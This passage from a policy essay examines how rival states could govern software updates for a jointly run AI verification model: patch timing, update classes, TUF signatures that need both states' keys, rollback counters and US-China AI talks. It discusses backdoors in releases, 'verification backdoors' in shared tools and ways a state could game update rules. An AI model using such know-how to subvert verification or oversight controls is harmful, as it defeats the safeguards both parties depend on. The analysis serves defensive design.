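The states also have to decide what happens while there is no verdict. On a railway, turning the signals red is safe because stopped trains don't collide, but suspending verification would give a violator what it wants. The agreement could allow a human inspection whenever the search traces the fault to the state that owns the log, or that state misses a deadline. It should not allow one after every mismatch, because B could then get into A's data centres by corrupting its own results. This rule works only if the search can identify who was at fault. If the states have settled for tolerances, the search may find every operation within its limits, and neither state could prove that the other had forced the mismatch.

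## Deciding which updates to accept, and how fast

States that share one software stack have to agree on every update and on when to install it, whereas two separately built systems would let each state fix its own software without asking the other. Delaying an update is risky because anyone can look up the known flaws in the old version. Installing it quickly is also risky because new code can contain a backdoor or an accidental bug. The XZ Utils backdoor and a bug that made cuBLAS leave out a scaling value both arrived in ordinary releases.

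### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Attackers can often find a flaw by comparing the fixed version of a program with the old one, so a fix also helps them. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. They attacked 36% of these within a day of publication, 63% within a week and 85% within 30 days. Rapid7 puts the share in the first week at 71%, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). CrowdStrike found that 88% of such intrusions in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports. Google's subsidiary Mandiant estimates that attacks in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the fix came out, according to ITmedia's *「90日間ログ保持」はもう古い*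 (2026).

All four companies sell security services, and these figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, which are rare. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared disclosures with observed attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. It observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). If delegates rushed in every fix, they would accept the risk of new code hundreds of times for each flaw that attackers used.

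But that ratio comes from ordinary networks. A joint model would interest intelligence services, which might save a flaw for this one machine and use it without anyone noticing.

AI has made the delegates' work harder, mainly by finding more flaws. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into attacks. Half of the flaws that AI had probably found allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, though this may largely reflect where researchers point their AI tools. After an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Google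 and Mandiant have since found an AI framework that exploits patched flaws without human input, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

The software around AI models has many security flaws. In the first eight months of 2026, researchers disclosed 212 in programs that run models, such as vLLM. Nearly a quarter involved network interfaces that required no password, or servers that attackers could use to send requests on their behalf. Such flaws can let an attacker copy a model's weights. Attackers are known to have used only a few of the flaws in AI-related software.

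GPU software has had serious flaws as well. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. Containers are software packages that a shared machine keeps separate from one another. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the whole machine with only three lines of instructions. NVIDIA needed two attempts to fix an earlier flaw in the same toolkit. It issues security bulletins for its GPU drivers several times a year. Many driver flaws help only an attacker who can already run a program on the machine, so a joint model on a machine that runs only approved programs and accepts no network requests would be much less exposed than a cloud server.

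### Four classes of update

The delegates can't spend the same effort on every update, so they could sort updates by their effect on the model's answers, using the classes proposed below.

| Class | Example | Evidence needed before installation |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on outputs | A fix to the program that copies logs onto the machine | Source review, matching rebuilds and identical logits on the shared prompts |
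| Numerical effect only | A faster kernel that adds numbers in a new order | Source review, matching rebuilds, a simple program that reproduces the new logits exactly, and verdict tests that include violations and borderline cases |
| Change of function | A longer input limit, or a new way of splitting text into tokens | Source review, matching rebuilds, new tests of everything the change affects, and consent from both governments |
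| Urgent security fix | A patch for a driver flaw that attackers are using | Review of the fix alone, matching rebuilds where source code exists, identical logits, and a deadline for the full review |

If an update includes a new compiler, the delegates should run DDC on it before they compile anything else.

A state that wanted to hurry a bad change past the reviewers would call it urgent, so the test results should determine an update's class, whatever the proposer calls it. If an urgent fix changes even one logit on the shared prompts, it should go through the slower procedure for numerical changes, and the delegates should protect the machine in some other way until they finish the review.

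Vendors often combine several kinds of change in one release. A small fix to an open kernel module in NVIDIA's driver may come with new closed firmware, which the delegates could not read. NVIDIA now publishes separate patches for cuBLAS, which are easier to handle because they change only one library, although its source is closed too.

### Who decides when the states disagree

The agreement also needs a default for when the two states cannot agree. One of them will sometimes prefer the default to a fair decision, and it can then get what it wants by causing a deadlock.

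**If each state has a veto**, the old version stays until both approve the new one, so neither has to run code it distrusts. But if A's intelligence service has been using a driver flaw to alter verdicts, A can keep its access when NVIDIA fixes the flaw by raising doubts about the patch. States do collect flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that two groups linked to China exploited one within 24 hours of its disclosure. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. Either state could therefore know about a flaw before the other does. The agreement could make blocking less useful by requiring the delegates to isolate the machine whenever either state blocks a security fix.

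Under **acceptance unless challenged in time**, an update goes in after, say, 30 days unless a state objects. A state could abuse this by proposing many updates at once, or one enormous update just before the other side's holidays, and hiding a flaw in the part that nobody has time to read. The delegates could limit how many lines of code may be under review at a time. They could also start the clock only when both sides have the complete source and build instructions, which Britain's inspectors waited years to get from Huawei. If a bare objection counts as a challenge, each state has a veto again, but if a state must prove sabotage, a well-disguised flaw will get through. A reasonable middle course would be to require a specific finding that the other side can repeat, such as a mismatched hash or a changed verdict.

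**A neutral technical panel** could break ties, but each state would try to fill it with friendly experts or pressure its members. The panel might also have no better access to closed firmware than the delegates. The board that oversaw the inspection of Huawei reached unanimous findings despite its members' opposing interests, which suggests that a panel could settle narrow factual questions. It would be less reliable at judging whether a strange but harmless-looking line of code was deliberate.

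**Automatic shutdown when a fix is overdue.** Under this rule, the model shuts down if the states have not installed a security fix by a deadline. This prevents a state from keeping the flawed version running by stalling, but a state that wants verification to stop can withhold its approval until the deadline passes. It could also keep flaws secret and publish one shortly before a log that could embarrass it is due. The agreement could reduce what that state gains from a shutdown by letting human inspectors in when it begins, but a state that wants inspections would then have a reason to stall.

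The states could choose a different default for each class of update. A veto suits updates that change what the software does, because the old version still does the agreed job. Updates that leave every logit unchanged could be accepted unless a state challenges them, because a long delay gains little. For an urgent fix, the states could isolate the machine first and shut it down only if the flaw can still be exploited. A state could still abuse any of these rules, but only openly and within a fixed time.

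### Signatures that need both states' keys

A written rule is weak if one state's operators can install whatever they like. The machine can enforce the rule itself by starting only software that has the required digital signatures. Each state keeps its own private keys, and the machine holds the matching public keys.

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open specification for distributing software even if an attacker steals some of the keys or takes over the download server. It divides the work among four signed files:

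1. The root file lists the keys that count and says how many of them must sign each kind of file.
2. The targets file lists the approved software, with the size and hash of each item.
3. The snapshot file records which versions of the targets files belong together, so that nobody can mix old and new ones.
4. The timestamp file names the newest snapshot and expires soon, so that nobody can hide an update for long by presenting an old list.

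Two states could adapt this by signing the targets file only after their rebuilds match and their tests have passed. If each state had only one key, losing either key would block all updates. If each state instead had three keys and the machine required four of the six signatures, neither state could approve anything alone, and the system would still work after the loss of any two keys. However, A could then approve an update without B's consent by bribing just one of B's key holders. If the machine required five signatures, A would need to bribe two, but the system could survive the loss of only one key.

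TUF also controls changes to the keys. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old and the new keys, so A cannot quietly remove B's keys.

The decision rules translate into different checks by the machine:

| Decision rule | What the machine requires |
|---|---|
| Veto for each side | Signatures from both states |
| Acceptance unless challenged | One state's signature, the end of the waiting period and no signed objection |
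| Neutral panel | Signatures from two of three parties: A, B and the panel |
| Automatic shutdown | An approval from both states that has not expired |

Some of these checks need more than keys. An operator could hide an objection from the machine, so the objecting state's delegate must be able to enter it in person. The waiting period and the expiry date need a clock that neither state can set alone. Ordinary TUF software refuses expired lists of updates but leaves the old program running, so the two states would have to add the shutdown themselves.

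A signature proves only that the key holders approved a file. The states must still trust the chip's start-up code to check signatures, and the vendor must no longer be able to authorise firmware on its own.

### Why old versions need their own safeguard

Both states' signatures on version 7 remain valid after version 8 fixes a flaw in it. An operator could reinstall version 7, and a machine that checked only signatures would accept it. TUF software therefore records the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. On the joint machine, that number should be kept in a hardware counter that can only go up, because an operator could restore an old copy of a number stored on disk.

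The states will sometimes have a good reason to return to an earlier version. If they had installed the CUDA update that broke cuBLAS, they would have wanted the previous version back as soon as they noticed the fault. They can restore the old files without lowering the counter by approving them again as version 9. But both states must sign the approval, and a state that benefits from the faulty update could refuse.

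The two states could avoid that deadlock by signing a fallback in advance. When they sign version 8, they would also sign an order to return to version 7's files, and either state could invoke the order during the next 30 days. The order must expire, because otherwise a state could keep it and later use it to bring back a flaw that version 8 had fixed. If version 8 fixes an urgent flaw, the fallback should also require the delegates to isolate the machine.

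Old versions should remain available on a separate test machine, because the states may need to rerun a verdict from years ago. The test machine can have its own keys so that its software will not start on the live machine.

### A driver flaw over thirty days

Suppose NVIDIA discloses a driver flaw and releases the patch on day 0. A working attack appears on day 5, and the full review ends on day 30. The states need a day to install a patch, disconnect the machine or switch it off. As in earlier examples, the model reads 3,000 logs a year.

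| Response | Days open to the attack over a network | Days running unreviewed code | Logs delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay connected and wait for the review | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch on day 1 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Isolate on day 1, patch on day 30 | 0 | 0 | Few, if delegates carry them in |
| Suspend on day 1, patch on day 30 | 0 | 0 | About 240 |

Whether to patch at once depends on two probabilities. Let p be the chance that someone successfully uses the flaw against the machine during the wait, and q the chance that the patch contains sabotage or a serious fault that the review would catch. If the two would do equal harm, patching at once is better when p is greater than q. For a server on the open internet, p can be high. Isolating the machine makes p much smaller, so the delegates can wait. But if they can't read the patched code and can only run tests, most of which take a few days, waiting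 the rest of the 30 days may raise q only a little.

People who work beside the isolated machine could still attack it, and a malicious log might trigger a flaw in the program that reads logs. A driver flaw is harder to trigger this way because a log's text has little influence on the commands the driver receives. If the delegates find that a log could trigger the flaw, they should suspend the model.

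Suspension is less disruptive than it seems, because the model could work through 240 delayed logs in 80 minutes at 20 seconds each. During the suspension, the inspected state should still hand over a hash of each log as usual, so that it cannot rewrite the logs later without being detected. The main risk is that a violation might continue for a month before anyone sees it. That could be acceptable if violations take years to matter, but not if a state could finish a prohibited training run in a few weeks.

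Attacks could also begin sooner than day 5. CrowdSec's figures suggest that attackers start using more than a third of exploited flaws within a day. If that happened here, a connected machine that waited for the review would be exposed for 29 days. If attackers had been using the flaw for a week before day 0, even a patch on day 1 would come eight days too late. Only a machine that was already isolated would have had any protection during that week, which is a strong reason to keep the joint model offline all the time. Two states that run the model on two systems can also patch one first and check that its outputs still match the other's.

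### Building the software together

Rival states could have fewer disputes over updates if they wrote the software together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) argue that joint work on verification tools would make both sides more likely to trust and use them. They want the cooperation to start as far down the stack as possible. They think rivals could work together more easily on verification tools and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluations.

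A joint model belongs to more than one of these areas because it is both a verification tool and shared infrastructure, and they consider shared infrastructure more open to misuse and tampering. They warn that a rival could hide "verification backdoors" in a jointly written tool and then pretend to comply with an agreement. Inspectors and developers might also learn about weaknesses in the other side's hardware.

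To counter backdoors, they propose developing the tools in the open and paying large bounties to people who find flaws. This would give outsiders a reason to examine code that might otherwise interest only the two delegations. But an intelligence service may pay more than the bounty for a flaw. Open development also shows third parties exactly what software the joint model runs on, though the two states already have to show each other the source code.

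Bucknall and colleagues point to earlier cooperation between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which was simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. This equipment did a narrow job and changed far less often than a machine-learning framework.

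The work on AI is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues say that small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still need to be built, and they call for pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break the proposed systems. They also want any enforcement action to require approval from several parties, for the same reason that a joint model's updates would need both states' keys. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification methods to need years of research and say that work on mutually trusted data centres must start early.

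### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have held talks on AI, but they have announced nothing close to a joint model. They held a dialogue devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

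Even these short announcements differed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council using "AI" throughout. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. States governing a joint model would need those answers before they could use a similar channel to report a flaw or a mismatched hash.

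US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would be a small step towards the protocols that a joint model needs.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also says he opposes "any form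 of globalist regulation" of AI. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The US tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it is trying to build its own chip stack. If that continues, the two countries will have less hardware and software in common, and a joint model would more likely have to run on two national systems than on one shared stack.
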